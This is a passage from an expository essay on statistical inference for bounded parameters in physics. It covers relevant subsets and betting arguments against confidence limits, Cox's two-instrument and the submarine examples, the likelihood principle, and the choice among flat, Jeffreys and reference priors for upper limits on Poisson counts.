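Paula therefore wins on average whatever the true value is. The overall coverage is still 90%. At μ = 0, for example, this is the average of 80% coverage for the negative half of the results and 100% for the positive half.

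She also doesn't need to wait for a negative result. If she bets whenever x is below 1, she still profits, because coverage among those results is at most 88%. Physicists already distrusted empty and very short intervals, but coverage also falls short in this wider set, which includes many ordinary results. Cousins, who worked with 95% limits, considered this the new part of his argument. He credits Gleser's comment on Mandelkern's article with first connecting the statistical literature on such subsets to bounded parameters in physics.

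### How strict should the criterion be?

Buehler called a subset of results relevant if its coverage differs from the stated level in the same direction, and by at least some fixed margin, for every value of the parameter. The negative results are a relevant subset because their coverage is always at least ten percentage points too low. If the difference is always in the same direction but can become arbitrarily small, the subset is only semi-relevant.

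If μ could take any value, coverage among negative results would still be below 90% for every μ, but it would approach 90% as μ became more negative, so the subset would be only semi-relevant. The boundary makes the subset relevant by excluding the values of μ for which Paula's advantage would be negligible.

Semi-relevant subsets are common, even for methods that few people want to abandon. Fisher wrote that Student's t, the standard method for an average when the spread is unknown, offered "no possibility of recognizing any subset of cases" with a different probability. But Buehler and a colleague found one in 1963, and Lawrence Brown generalised the result in 1967. The t interval covers too often when the average is small compared with the observed spread, so it must cover slightly too rarely the rest of the time. G. K. Robinson then proved that the t interval has no relevant subset in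 which coverage is too low. He concluded that it would be too strict to require a method to have no semi-relevant subsets, and about right to require it to have no relevant subsets with low coverage. Subsets with high coverage are less worrying because the intervals there are merely conservative.

In 1979 Robinson extended the theory to bettors who can vary their stakes and proved that the interval x ± 1.64 has no semi-relevant subsets when μ is unbounded.

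Here is the coverage of three 90% methods among negative results when μ is bounded:

| True μ | Standard limit | Feldman–Cousins | CLs, or flat prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 68% | 95% | 100% |
| 1 | 37% | 74% | 95% |
| 2 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

If Paula bets against the Feldman–Cousins intervals whenever x is negative, she loses on average at μ = 0 and μ = 0.5 but wins on average at μ = 1, so she can't tell whether the bet is good without knowing μ. Cousins suspects the method may have semi-relevant subsets, but he hasn't found any.

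The criterion has a loophole. Suppose Peter reports the single value zero whenever his interval would have been empty. His coverage at μ = 0 is then 100% for any subset, so Paula can no longer be sure of winning in the long run. But his coverage is unchanged at every other value of μ. At μ = 0.01, coverage among negative results is still just under 80%. A power-constrained limit meets the criterion in the same way, because it always covers values below its floor. With the 16% threshold, coverage among negative results is only 74% for a value just above the floor. Cousins doesn't think that such changes solve the problem, and he asks supporters of power constraints to explain how the theory should apply to them. He admits that he has no better generalisation.

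### Why a proper prior protects an interval

If Peter's intervals are 90% credible intervals from a proper prior (one whose total weight is one), Paula cannot find a relevant subset or even a semi-relevant one. David Wallace showed this in 1959 for confidence intervals that are also credible intervals, and Donald Pierce and Robinson later extended the result.

To see why, take any subset C of the possible results and average over both the prior and the data. Let A mean that the interval contains μ, and let m(x) be the probability density of x averaged over the prior. Then

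∫ P(A and C | μ) π(μ) dμ = ∫ P(A | x) m(x) dx = 0.9 × ∫ P(C | μ) π(μ) dμ,

where the middle integral runs over the results in C. The second equality holds because P(A | x), the posterior probability that the interval contains μ, is 0.9 for every x. If coverage within C were below 90% for every μ, the left side would be smaller than the right side, which is impossible. So if coverage within C is too low for some values of μ, it must be too high for others.

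The argument can fail for an improper prior, because the integrals may be infinite. The flat prior on μ ≥ 0 is improper, but Paula still cannot be sure of winning against its upper limits. Suppose we replace it with the proper prior λe^(−λμ), for any positive λ. With a Gaussian likelihood, this has the same effect as lowering x by λ, so the 90% credible limit is the flat-prior limit for x − λ, which is always lower than the limit for x. The flat-prior interval therefore contains a 90% credible interval from a proper prior, to which the argument applies.

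This protects Peter only against bets that win for every value of μ. Someone who knows that μ lies in a certain range may still find a bet that wins in that range.

### Two instruments

In the bounded Gaussian model, it isn't obvious which subset Peter should use to judge his interval. In 1958 David Cox published an example without a boundary in which the choice seems much clearer. An experimenter picks one of two instruments at random, knows which one it is, and makes a single measurement with it. Müller and Norets (2016), in *Credibility of Confidence Sets in Nonstandard Econometric Problems*, give a version in which the instruments have standard deviations of 1 and 5.

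The natural 95% interval is the measurement plus or minus 1.96 standard deviations of the instrument used. But another method also has 95% coverage:

| Instrument used | Natural interval | Alternative interval | Coverage of the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation 1 | ± 1.96 | ± 2.58 | 99% |
| Standard deviation 5 | ± 9.80 | ± 8.50 | 91% |

The alternative is about 6% shorter on average because it saves more length on the poor instrument than it adds on the good one. A frequentist who cares only about overall coverage and average length should prefer it. But anyone who has just used the poor instrument knows that the method has 91% coverage with that instrument, not 95%, and Paula would bet against every interval it produces there.

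Most people would calculate coverage separately for each instrument, which gives the natural interval. The choice of instrument is ancillary, like the number of background events in a counting experiment. Conditioning on it uses only frequentist probabilities and no prior.

Conditioning on the instrument used means giving up the best average performance over the whole experiment, including the random choice of instrument. Welch discussed a similar problem in 1939 and preferred overall performance. The statistician D. A. S. Fraser finds it extraordinary that Welch and Cox came to opposite views on conditioning, but he notes that they had different aims. Welch treated statistics as a theory of decisions, and Cox treated it as a theory of inference.

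### The lost submarine

Welch's problem became the basis of a widely discussed example in psychology, published in *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* (Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues, 2016). In the example, a submarine 10 metres long is lost, and its rescue hatch is exactly in the middle. Two bubbles rise independently from random points along its length. The rescuers see where the bubbles surface and have one chance to drop a line to the hatch.

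The hatch must be within 5 metres of both bubbles. If the bubbles are d metres apart, the possible positions form a stretch 10 − d metres long, centred on their midpoint. The farther apart the bubbles are, the more precisely they locate the hatch.

Morey and colleagues compare several 50% intervals for the hatch's position, all centred on the midpoint between the two bubbles. One extends 1.46 metres either way, because the midpoint is within that distance of the hatch half the time. The most powerful interval, which excludes wrong positions most often, runs from one bubble to the other if they are less than 5 metres apart and otherwise covers all the possible positions. The Bayesian interval from a flat prior covers the middle half of the possible positions.

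Given d, the hatch is equally likely to turn out at any point of the possible stretch over repeated trials, so the coverage of each interval is the share of the stretch it occupies:

| Distance between bubbles | Length of possible stretch | Most powerful | Fixed length | Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 9.5 m | 5% | 31% | 50% |
| 2 m | 8 m | 25% | 37% | 50% |
| 5 m | 5 m | 100% | 59% | 50% |
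| 9 m | 1 m | 100% | 100% | 50% |

The most powerful method can give the same interval for very different data. If the bubbles surface at 1 and 1.5 metres along some line on the surface, the interval runs from 1 to 1.5 metres. It is the same if they surface at −3.5 and 6 metres. Both are called 50% confidence intervals, but the method is right about 5% of the time in the first case and always right in the second, and the rescuers can tell the two cases apart from where the bubbles surface.

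When Andrew Gelman's blog discussed a draft of the paper, one commenter objected that its example was invented and that no sane person would accept such an interval. One of the paper's authors replied that this was the point, because if a method can have correct coverage and still be absurd, correct coverage cannot be what makes other intervals sensible. This is a fair reply to anyone who relies on coverage alone, but it doesn't show that the intervals scientists normally use are just as bad.

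*Statistics Wars and Submarines*, a post on the blog Replication Index, objects that the dispute makes no practical difference to the rescuers, because they should drop the line at the midpoint whichever interval they prefer. That is true of this rescue, but the choice of interval would matter if they had to decide how wide an area to search. The post also argues that without other relevant information, it is reasonable to judge a single case by the long-run success rate. Morey and colleagues could agree, because the rescuers in their example do have other relevant information, the distance between the bubbles.

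In a commentary on the paper, Perezgonzalez (2017) partly supports its argument but suggests that confidence and credible intervals may not differ meaningfully in practice when the priors are uninformative. This is true for many ordinary Gaussian problems but not for the submarine example. When the bubbles are half a metre apart, a flat prior gives a credible interval 4.75 metres long, while the most powerful method gives a confidence interval half a metre long.

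Before the submarine paper, Spanos (2012) made a more technical criticism in *Revisiting the Berger location model*, arguing that a simpler example of the same type is "rigged". In that example, each of two measurements is either one unit too high or one unit too low, with equal probability. If the measurements differ, the true value is exactly halfway between them. If they agree, one guesses that both are too high. That guess is right half the time, so the method has 75% coverage overall. Spanos objects that the range of possible data depends on the unknown value, and that the coverage calculation implicitly assigns probabilities to that value.

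The second objection is wrong because the 25% is a probability of the data, not of the parameter. The method fails only if both measurements are too low, which has a probability of 25% whatever the true value is. The first objection is stronger, because a sharp cut-off in the data creates unusually large differences between results. The submarine example also has such a cut-off. The bounded Gaussian model does not, since x can take any value whatever μ is, but the standard limit still has a relevant subset there.

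### The likelihood principle

Conditioning on the instrument used excludes measurements that the experimenter could have made with the other instrument. The likelihood principle, which critics applied to zero counts, goes further and excludes every result except the one observed.

The likelihood principle can conflict with confidence limits even without a boundary or background. Suppose two experimenters study identical radioactive sources. The first counts for exactly one hour and records three decays. The second plans to stop at the third decay, which comes after exactly one hour. If r is the decay rate per hour, both likelihoods are proportional to r³e^(−r), so the principle treats the results as equivalent. But the 90% upper confidence limit on r is 6.68 for the first experimenter and 5.32 for the second. The limits differ because the first is based on the probability of three or fewer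 decays in an hour, while the second is based on the probability that the third decay takes an hour or more, which means two or fewer decays in the first hour. With a flat prior, both experimenters would get a credible limit of 6.68, although some objective priors also depend on the stopping plan.

In 1962 Allan Birnbaum argued that the likelihood principle follows from two ideas that many frequentists accept. The first is conditioning of the kind Cox proposed, and the second is that we may ignore features of the data that carry no information about the parameter. Statisticians and philosophers still dispute his proof. Many frequentists condition on the instrument but insist that the stopping plan matters, because it affects the error rates of the instrument actually used.

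The t interval violates the likelihood principle but has no relevant subset in which its coverage is too low. Violating the principle therefore doesn't guarantee such a subset, although Casella cites work suggesting that it leads immediately to relevant subsets.

### Seidenfeld and Mayo on trivial intervals

The philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld raised a similar problem in 1979 with intervals that are certain to be right. In his example, a single measurement X is equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and an unknown value θ. The best two-sided 95% interval runs from X to 20X, so a measurement of 10 gives 10 to 200. Suppose we also know that θ cannot be above 15. The interval becomes 10 to 15, which contains every value still possible. The same happens for any measurement of 0.75 or more. Seidenfeld thought it wrong to call an interval a 95% interval when it is certain to be correct. He presents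 this in *On After-Trial Properties of Best Neyman-Pearson Confidence Intervals* as part of a broader criticism that aiming for the most powerful test beforehand can misrepresent what the data show afterwards.

Deborah Mayo replied in *In Defense of the Neyman-Pearson Theory of Confidence Intervals* (1981) that he had misread the confidence level. She distinguishes initial precision, the probability before the measurement that the method will give a correct interval, from final precision, the probability that a particular interval is correct. Neyman's theory offers only initial precision, so a 95% interval keeps its confidence level even when it is trivial. She argues that critics who demand a measure of final precision assume what they need to prove.

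She also criticises Seidenfeld's alternative interval, which is less often trivial. For a measurement of 10, it includes 10 to 10.05 and 10.58 to 15 but leaves out the values in between. The data give no reason to reject those values, so the method avoids triviality only by arbitrarily excluding them. This is a good objection, and it shows that an informative interval is not necessarily a sensible one.

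Her third argument is less successful. She says that with a known upper bound, a frequentist should use a one-sided interval, from X/0.95 to 15. For a measurement of 10, this gives 10.53 to 15, which is not trivial. But if X is above 14.25, the lower end is above 15 and the interval contains no possible value, which happens 5% of the time when θ is 15. Mayo acknowledges this difficulty in a footnote, crediting Seidenfeld, and suggests reporting the single value 15 or lengthening the interval. Her one-sided interval therefore has the same defect as the standard upper limit near zero, and reporting the single value 15 is the loophole that worried Cousins.

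Coverage is also lower among the non-trivial intervals. If θ is 10, the two-sided method misses when X is below 0.5. Only the 7.5% of measurements below 0.75 give non-trivial intervals. These include all the misses, so their coverage is only 33%.

Mayo's distinction between initial and final precision still holds despite these problems. It clarifies why Neyman's supporters reject the betting argument's premise that someone who states 90% confidence should accept bets at nine to one after seeing the data. If Neyman offered those odds before the experiment, or on every result without exception, Paula would make no profit. Fisher and Cox instead reject the premise that coverage over every possible result is the right probability to report. They want the probability among comparable results. Supporters of the likelihood principle reject the use of any unobserved result, so they have to accept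 intervals whose coverage may vary with the true value.

Neyman's position is consistent, but it gives a physicist little reason to trust a particular limit. Mayo's 1981 paper deferred the positive case, but in later work she argued that error rates matter because they measure a method's capacity to detect mistakes in the case at hand. That is a better reason, but it doesn't obviously support the standard limit near a boundary. A measurement of −1 gives a limit of 0.28, which excludes μ = 0.5. The experiment would give a higher result 93% of the time if μ were 0.5, but also 84% of the time if μ were zero. It has so little ability to distinguish the two values that it has hardly put μ = 0.5 to a serious test.

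### Changing the stated confidence

One response is to keep the interval but let its stated confidence depend on the data. Jack Kiefer began work of this kind in the 1970s, and James Berger later proposed reporting an "estimated confidence". Berger required that, for every true value of the parameter, the average stated confidence be no higher than the actual coverage.

We can do this for the standard 90% limit by using its posterior probability under a flat prior. The stated confidence for a result x is then

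1 − 0.1/Φ(x), or zero if x is below −1.28.

The reported confidence is 90% for x = 3, 88% for x = 1, 80% for x = 0 and 37% for x = −1. It is never more than 90%, so it meets Berger's condition. An experimenter who measured −1 would report an upper limit of 0.28 with 37% confidence, which is a much better warning than the limit alone.

Deciding which coverage figure to report is difficult without a prior. Buehler noticed that a result can belong to overlapping subsets with opposite biases. For example, x = −0.5 belongs both to the negative results, where the standard limit has at most 80% coverage, and to the results above −1, where coverage is more than 90% for every μ. Cousins finds that the conditional programme has not produced a general solution.

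Casella would first make sure that the stated confidence is reasonable given the data, and then look for the best available frequentist guarantee. He also considered a proposal to report both kinds of confidence for each interval. He thought it sensible, but believed practitioners were unlikely to adopt it because they prefer a single number. Physicists also find it hard to compare limits at 37% and 90% confidence.

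### Making the interval safe from bets

Müller and Norets keep the stated level and change the interval. They call a confidence set bet-proof if no strategy of betting against it wins on average for every value of the parameter. A set is bet-proof if it contains a credible set of the same level from some prior. They therefore start with a credible set and add the values needed for the right coverage, keeping the average length as short as possible.

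They tested the approach on problems in econometrics where the usual intervals fail. In one problem, the unknown is how quickly a time series returns to its average. Their interval is on average up to 11% shorter than one of the standard intervals they examined and up to 7% shorter than the other, so protection from bets does not always make intervals longer. In another problem, economists estimate the effect of a cause using a second variable, called an instrument, that is only weakly related to the cause. The standard interval includes every possible value when the data are very uninformative, and this is offset by covering the true value too rarely the rest of the time. The new interval is the same as the standard one for very weak and very strong data but up to about 20% longer in between.

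The bounded Gaussian model shows how much depends on the prior. Take the credible limit from the prior λe^(−λμ), and whenever it is lower than x + 1.28, raise it to that value. The result has at least 90% coverage because it contains the standard interval. It is also bet-proof because it contains a credible interval from a proper prior. Here are the 90% upper limits for two choices of λ:

| x | Standard limit | Bet-proof, λ = 100 | Bet-proof, λ = 1 | Flat prior |
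|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.28 | 1.28 | 1.28 | 1.64 |
| −1 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.84 | 1.15 |
| −2 | none | 0.02 | 0.64 | 0.84 |

With λ = 100, the prior has a mean of 0.01, so it is concentrated near μ = 0. The bet-proof limit is then almost the same as the standard one and still gives the very short intervals that physicists object to. The only reason Paula cannot be sure of beating it is that μ might be below 0.02. Her bets on negative results would still win on average for nearly every larger value.

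Bet-proofness therefore rules out empty intervals but not nearly empty ones. With λ = 1 the limits look more reasonable and lose little power. If μ is zero, they exclude μ = 1 in 34% of experiments, compared with 39% for the standard limit and 8% for the flat prior. But choosing λ = 1 means assuming that μ is probably comparable to the instrument's resolution, and an experimenter would need some reason to believe that.

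## Which prior counts as objective for a bounded parameter?

An experimenter who cannot justify a value such as λ = 1 may prefer an objective prior, one that comes from a formal rule, but there are several competing rules. Berger, Bernardo and Sun, in *Objective Bayesian Inference and its Relationship to Frequentism*, developed or refined one of them, but they hold that "there is no unambiguous objectivity". They look for priors that add as little information as possible and work well in practice, and they hope statisticians will agree to use them.

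The choice of prior can matter a lot near a boundary, where the data are often weak, but it hardly matters when there is plenty of data. Suppose a search expects no background and sees no events. A flat prior on the expected number of signal events, μ, gives a 90% upper limit of 2.30, and the Jeffreys prior, proportional to 1/√μ, gives 1.35. A prior proportional to 1/μ gives no limit, because the posterior can't be normalized.

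### The flat prior

With a flat prior on the signal mean s, the upper limit for a zero count is 2.30 whatever the expected background b, and the CLs limit is the same.

Narsky, in *Estimation of Upper Limits Using a Poisson Statistic*, says that Thomas Bayes and Pierre-Simon Laplace chose flat priors by intuition. Berger and colleagues give them more credit. Bayes wanted to estimate a probability from a number of successes, and he argued that every possible number of successes should be equally likely beforehand. A flat prior achieves this. It does the same for a count without background, because

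∫₀^∞ e^(−s) sⁿ / n! ds = 1 for every n.

The argument fails when there is a background. The integral then equals the probability of n or fewer background events, which for b = 3 is 5% at n = 0 and close to 100% for high counts.

Feldman and Cousins knew of no basis in Bayesian theory for the Particle Data Group's flat prior. They attributed it to a wish for limits that are conservative by frequentist standards. The flat prior is also conservative in a Bayesian sense, because anyone who thinks larger signals are less probable, and so uses a prior that decreases with s, gets a smaller upper limit from the same data.

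Casella objected that the flat prior makes upper limits too high. The prior puts as much weight between 1,000 and 1,001 events as between 0 and 1, so nearly all its weight is on signals far larger than anyone expects. The likelihood removes most of this excess, but not all. With no background, the posterior mean is n + 1 when the experiment records n events.

### Mass or squared mass?

A prior that is flat in one variable is usually not flat in another. Tritium experiments measure the neutrino's squared mass, m², but physicists also want to know the mass m. A small step dm in the mass corresponds to a step of 2m dm in the squared mass. A prior flat in m² is therefore proportional to m as a density in m, so it puts little weight on small masses. A prior flat in m is proportional to 1/m as a density in m², so it favours small values of m².

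Suppose an experiment estimates the squared mass as exactly zero, with a standard deviation of 1 eV². These are the 90% upper limits:

| Prior | Limit on squared mass | Limit on mass |
|---|---|---|
| Flat in squared mass | 1.64 eV² | 1.28 eV |
| Flat in mass | 1.23 eV² | 1.11 eV |

Zech thinks this inconsistency seldom matters in practice. For the Z boson, whose mass is far from zero and precisely measured, a flat prior on the squared mass would give almost the same result as a flat prior on the mass, because the relation between the two variables is nearly linear over such a short interval, though not for a mass near zero.

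Zech recommends always using a flat prior but choosing the variable with care. Suppose a particle decays after a time t and we want its mean life τ. With a flat prior on τ, the posterior is proportional to e^(−t/τ)/τ, which has an infinite integral and so gives no limit. A flat prior on the decay rate 1/τ does give one, and Zech recommends it. He points out that any prior becomes flat in a suitable variable. His convention therefore makes results easier to present, but the physicist still has to choose a prior by choosing the variable.

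### The logarithmic prior

Harold Jeffreys proposed the prior 1/θ for any parameter θ that can take any positive value. It is flat in the logarithm of θ, so it gives equal weight to the ranges 0.001 to 0.01 and 1 to 10. It also keeps its form if we replace θ with a power of θ, so we get the same prior whether we apply the rule to mass or to squared mass.

The physicist Edwin Jaynes reached the same prior by thinking about units. Someone who knows nothing about a rate per hour also knows nothing about the same rate per minute, so the prior should have the same form for both, and only 1/θ meets this requirement.

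However, the prior is useless for a zero count. The posterior is proportional to e^(−s)/s, and the area under this curve is infinite because of the values next to zero. If we cut the prior off at some small value to make the area finite, the 90% limit depends on the cutoff:

| Smallest signal allowed | 90% upper limit |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.66 |
| 0.001 | 0.44 |
| one millionth | 0.18 |
| one billionth | 0.08 |

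As the cutoff approaches zero, so does the limit.

A known background makes the problem worse, because the likelihood at s = 0 is then above zero for every count and the area is always infinite. Even a hundred events over an expected background of three would leave all the posterior weight at s = 0. In the Gaussian model, a prior of 1/μ likewise gives no limit for any measurement.

Narsky mentions that one can avoid this by applying Jaynes's argument to the total mean, which gives the prior 1/(s + b). He says that this prior also gives no limit for a zero count. That is true without background, but for b = 3 the area under the posterior is finite and the limit is 1.89.

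### Jeffreys's rule

Jeffreys also devised a more general rule. It uses the Fisher information, which measures how sharply the data can be expected to distinguish a parameter value from its neighbours. For a single parameter it is the average curvature of the log-likelihood:

I(s) = −E[∂² ln P(n | s) / ∂s²],

where E is the average over the counts that the experiment might record if s were the true value. Jeffreys's prior is the square root of I(s).

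For a count with known background, the log-likelihood is

ln P(n | s) = n ln(s + b) − (s + b) − ln n!

Differentiating twice gives −n/(s + b)². The average count is s + b, so

I(s) = (s + b)/(s + b)² = 1/(s + b), and π(s) ∝ 1/√(s + b).

The square root makes the rule independent of the choice of variable. If we describe the signal by another quantity φ, the Fisher information for φ is I(s)(ds/dφ)², and its square root is √I(s) multiplied by |ds/dφ|. A probability density gains the same factor when we change variables from s to φ, so applying the rule to φ gives the same prior as applying it to s and then converting to φ.

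Jeffreys's prior is flat in √(s + b), the square root of the mean count. Poisson scatter grows with the mean, but the square root of the count scatters by about one half whether the mean is 10 or 1,000. The prior is therefore flat on a scale where the experiment is about equally precise at every mean. Narsky describes how the statisticians George Box and George Tiao used this property to derive the same prior.

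For a zero count without background, the posterior is proportional to e^(−s)/√s. The area under this curve near zero is now finite, and the 90% upper limit is 1.35. With an expected background of b = 3, the posterior is proportional to e^(−s)/√(s + 3), and the limit is 2.08.

In the Gaussian model, the Fisher information is the same for every μ, so Jeffreys's prior is flat. The boundary only removes the negative values. For a squared neutrino mass with Gaussian errors, Jeffreys's rule gives a prior that is flat in m², and an analyst who starts from the mass gets the equivalent prior, proportional to m.

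### Reference priors

José Bernardo proposed a different principle in 1979, and he and James Berger later extended it. They choose the prior that lets the data contribute as much information as possible. For a single experiment, the expected information is

∫∫ p(x | θ) π(θ) ln[π(θ | x)/π(θ)] dx dθ,

the average logarithm of the ratio of the posterior to the prior. A sharply peaked prior scores badly because it leaves little for the data to add.

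Maximising this information for one experiment usually gives an odd prior that allows only a few separate values of θ. Bernardo therefore imagined repeating the experiment and took the limit as the number of repetitions grows. The information then measures everything the experimenter doesn't yet know about θ, and the prior that maximises it is the reference prior.

For a single parameter in a well-behaved model, the reference prior is Jeffreys's prior. Casadei (2011), in *Reference analysis of the signal + background model in counting experiments*, confirms that the reference prior for a signal s with exactly known background b is 1/√(s + b).

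Jeffreys's rule and the reference prior rule can differ when the range of possible data depends on the parameter. In Seidenfeld's example, where X can fall anywhere between zero and θ, Jeffreys's rule doesn't apply, but the reference prior is 1/θ. Without an upper bound on θ, the 95% credible interval starting at X runs to 20X, the same as the confidence interval that Seidenfeld criticised. If θ cannot exceed 15 and X is 10, cutting the prior off at 15 gives an interval from 10 to 14.6, which leaves out the possible values between 14.6 and 15.

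### The limits compared

Narsky gives a formula that covers most of these priors. For a prior proportional to 1/(s + b)^m, the 90% upper limit is the value of u for which

Γ(n − m + 1, u + b) = 0.1 × Γ(n − m + 1, b),

where Γ(p, y) is the area under t^(p−1) e^(−t) from y upward. The flat prior has m = 0 and Jeffreys's prior has m = 1/2.

| Prior | n = 0, b = 0 | n = 1, b = 0 | n = 0, b = 3 | n = 1, b = 3 | n = 3, b = 3 | n = 10, b = 3 |
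|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 2.30 | 3.89 | 2.30 | 2.84 | 4.36 | 12.41 |
| 1/√(s + b) | 1.35 | 3.13 | 2.08 | 2.55 | 3.92 | 11.81 |
| 1/(s + b) | none | 2.30 | 1.89 | 2.30 | 3.52 | 11.21 |
| 1/s | none | 2.30 | none | none | none | none |

Using the prior 1/(s + b) is equivalent to using a flat prior with one fewer event, and using Jeffreys's prior is equivalent to using a flat prior with half an event fewer. Removing half an event barely changes the limit for a count of ten, but lowers it by 41% for a count of zero without background.

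Berger and colleagues give an example in which the prior matters little. If 5 of 30 trials succeed, the average success probability is 0.188 with a flat prior and 0.177 with Jeffreys's prior. This difference of about 0.01 is small compared with the uncertainty of about 0.07. The prior can matter much more in searches that find nothing.

### Should the prior depend on the experiment?

Jeffreys's prior depends on the expected background, which is a property of the detector, but a physicist's opinion about how often a nucleus decays shouldn't depend on the detector's shielding. With this prior, an expected background of only 0.1 events raises the limit for a zero count from 1.35 to 1.60, and the limit approaches 2.30 as the background grows.

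The likelihood for a zero count is e^(−s) in all these cases, but the upper limit from Jeffreys's prior rises with b, which violates the likelihood principle. Feldman–Cousins limits also violate it, but they fall as b rises. Removing the background therefore lowers the limit from Jeffreys's prior, but this reduction comes entirely from the prior.

Because Jeffreys's prior depends on the expected background, the limit from combined results also depends on which experiment is analyzed first. Suppose two equally large experiments look for the same signal, one with no expected background and one with b = 3, and neither records any events. An analyst who starts with Jeffreys's prior for the experiment without background and then adds the other result gets a 90% limit of 0.68 events per experiment. Starting with the other experiment gives 1.08. A Jeffreys prior for the two experiments together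 gives 0.71, but the analyst then has to discard the earlier posteriors. A flat prior gives 1.15 in either order.

The Jeffreys prior also depends on the stopping rule. For the experimenter who counted for a fixed hour and recorded three decays, the prior on the decay rate r is proportional to 1/√r, and the upper limit is 6.01 decays per hour. For the one who stopped at the third decay, which also took an hour, the Fisher information is 3/r², so the prior is proportional to 1/r and the limit is 5.32. The limits differ by 13% even though the likelihoods are proportional.

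Berger (2004), in *The Case for Objective Bayesian Analysis*, argues that objectivity only makes sense relative to some frame of reference, and that the natural frame is the statistical model, which includes the design of the experiment. He accepts that using this frame violates the likelihood principle, but says the violations are usually extremely minor in practice.

The stopping-rule example supports him, at least roughly, but the zero count doesn't, because the limit for b = 3 is 54% higher than the limit for b = 0 although the likelihoods have the same shape. Anyone who thinks background events that did not occur should be irrelevant would have to choose a prior that does not depend on b. The flat prior is one. Another is 1/√s, which gives a limit of 1.35 for every background but is Jeffreys's prior only when b = 0.

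### Priors with infinite weight

Flat, logarithmic and Jeffreys priors on s ≥ 0 are all improper. Their total weight is infinite, so they are not probability distributions, and Bayes' theorem doesn't strictly apply.

Berger and colleagues justify improper priors as approximations to proper ones. They cut the prior off to make it proper, compute the posterior, and then move the cutoff further out. If the posterior from the uncut prior has a finite area, the posteriors from the cut-off priors converge to it. With a flat prior and a zero count, cutting the prior off at s = 10 changes the limit of 2.30 by less than 0.001.

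If the posterior has an infinite area, a cutoff only hides the problem, because the limit then depends on where the cutoff is, as it did for 1/s. Berger gives the same warning about "vague" proper priors, which analysts often use because they seem safer. For example, a gamma distribution with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 10 is proper but closely resembles 1/s, and 86% of its weight is below 0.00001. After a zero count, it gives a 90% upper limit of 0.000015 events.

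Andrew Gelman (2006), in a blog post with the same title as Berger's article, says that Berger favours certain improper priors unnecessarily. He prefers proper priors that are vague or weakly informative, combined with model checks. The gamma example shows that a large standard deviation isn't enough to make a prior weakly informative. It doesn't refute Gelman's view, because nobody who looked at where that prior puts most of its probability would call it weakly informative.

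An analysis that cuts off a prior must also justify the cutoff. *Exploring the Evidence for Evolving Dark Energy with the Jeffreys prior* (2026) calls its approach "semi-objective" because it has to restrict Jeffreys's prior to a chosen range. The paper compares cosmological models by their average likelihood over the prior. In one test of how the range affects the result, the logarithm of this average changed by 0.1 with Jeffreys's prior and by 1.36 with a uniform prior. Jeffreys's prior can therefore be less sensitive to its cutoff than a uniform prior, although the paper tested this for model comparison and not for limits.

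Another objection concerns betting. For a Gaussian measurement x of μ without a boundary, the flat prior gives a 50% probability that μ is below x. Berger cites Robinson's work as showing that a bettor could profit from anyone who offered bets at those odds. He concludes that the betting standard is too strict for reporting results, since nearly every objective method would give 50%.

### Stating real prior knowledge

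Feldman and Cousins consider the search for an ignorance prior misguided. They point out that using a flat prior means choosing the variable in which it is flat, which they think is as hard as choosing the prior directly. The interval that results from a flat prior doesn't necessarily match any scientist's beliefs, and it isn't a confidence interval either. They see the ability to include what scientists already know as the strength of Bayesian methods, but they prefer confidence intervals for publishing results.

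A simple family of priors shows what including knowledge would do. Suppose a physicist's prior for s is exponential with mean M. After a zero count, the 90% upper limit is 2.30 × M/(1 + M), whatever the background:

| Signal expected beforehand, M | 90% upper limit |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.21 |
| 1 | 1.15 |
| 10 | 2.09 |

From the same data, a sceptic and an enthusiast with different priors can publish limits that differ by a factor of ten. Narsky reports that particle physicists also worry about priors that include earlier experiments, because the new result is then no longer independent of those experiments and can't be combined with them in a simple weighted average.

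Evans and Zheng (2026), in *Confidence, Statistical Evidence and Relative Belief*, accept that a prior is a personal choice but point out that the statistical model is one too. They require proper priors and test them against the data. With no expected background, the prior of the sceptic with M = 0.1 gives ten or more events a probability of about 4 in 100 billion, so observing ten would show a severe conflict. A zero count would be a much weaker test, since its probability is 91% under the sceptic's prior and 9% under the prior of the enthusiast with M = 10.

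They also report a different kind of interval, which contains the values that the data have made more probable. For an exponential prior with M = 5 and a zero count, it contains all signals below 1.79 and has a posterior probability of 88%. This lets the reader separate what the data added from what the analyst already believed, but the interval still depends on M.

### Objective priors as a reporting convention

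In 2006, the journal *Bayesian Analysis* published Berger's article with a case for subjective priors and several comments. Goldstein (2006) argued in *Subjective Bayesian Analysis* that only subjective methods can deal with many important practical problems. O'Hagan (2006) called objective Bayesian methods a "dangerous heresy" in *Science, subjectivity and software*, although he admitted that his language was deliberately dramatic. In *Does it make sense to be an "objective Bayesian"?*, Fienberg (2006) considered the search for the objective prior fruitless and noted that the likelihood is subjective as well.

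Berger agrees with much of this. He says that the choice of model usually affects the answer much more than the choice of prior. He also calls subjective analysis "indispensable", as Kadane (2006) points out in *Is "Objective Bayesian Analysis" objective, Bayesian, or wise?*. In his *Rejoinder* (2006), Berger warned that he was taking a more extreme position than he perhaps believed.

He wants objective priors to provide a good way to communicate what the data and the model imply in a particular kind of problem. He does not defend them as descriptions of ignorance. His aim is more limited than finding a single coherent method for learning from data without prior opinions, which he doubts anyone will do. Where no best method exists, he would settle for a convention that the profession agrees to use.

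Part of Berger's case is practical. Scientists turn to statistics largely because they want objective support for their conclusions, and many will not use a method that requires their opinions. Opinions are also hard to collect. Berger worked on a study of vehicle fuel economy with about 3,000 parameters, in which statistically trained engineers needed extensive coaching to state their priors. At first, different experts' priors almost never overlapped.

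This is a reasonable defence for a collaboration of hundreds of physicists, who are unlikely to agree on a personal prior. It also answers Feldman and Cousins's complaint that the interval matches nobody's beliefs, because a convention doesn't have to match anyone's. But people must agree on the convention. Berger expects one prior to emerge as the clear winner in many standard problems, and usually favours the reference prior. Particle physicists have mostly used the flat prior. In *Reference priors for high energy physics*, Demortier, Jain and Prosper (2010) called flat priors "conceptually and practically flawed" but acknowledged that reference priors had not yet been widely adopted in the field.

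Until physicists agree on a prior, readers need to know which one an experiment used. With no background and no events, switching from a flat prior to the reference prior lowers the limit from 2.30 to 1.35. To get the same improvement with a flat prior, the experiment would have to collect 70% more data and still observe no events.

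## What changes when background and efficiency are also uncertain?

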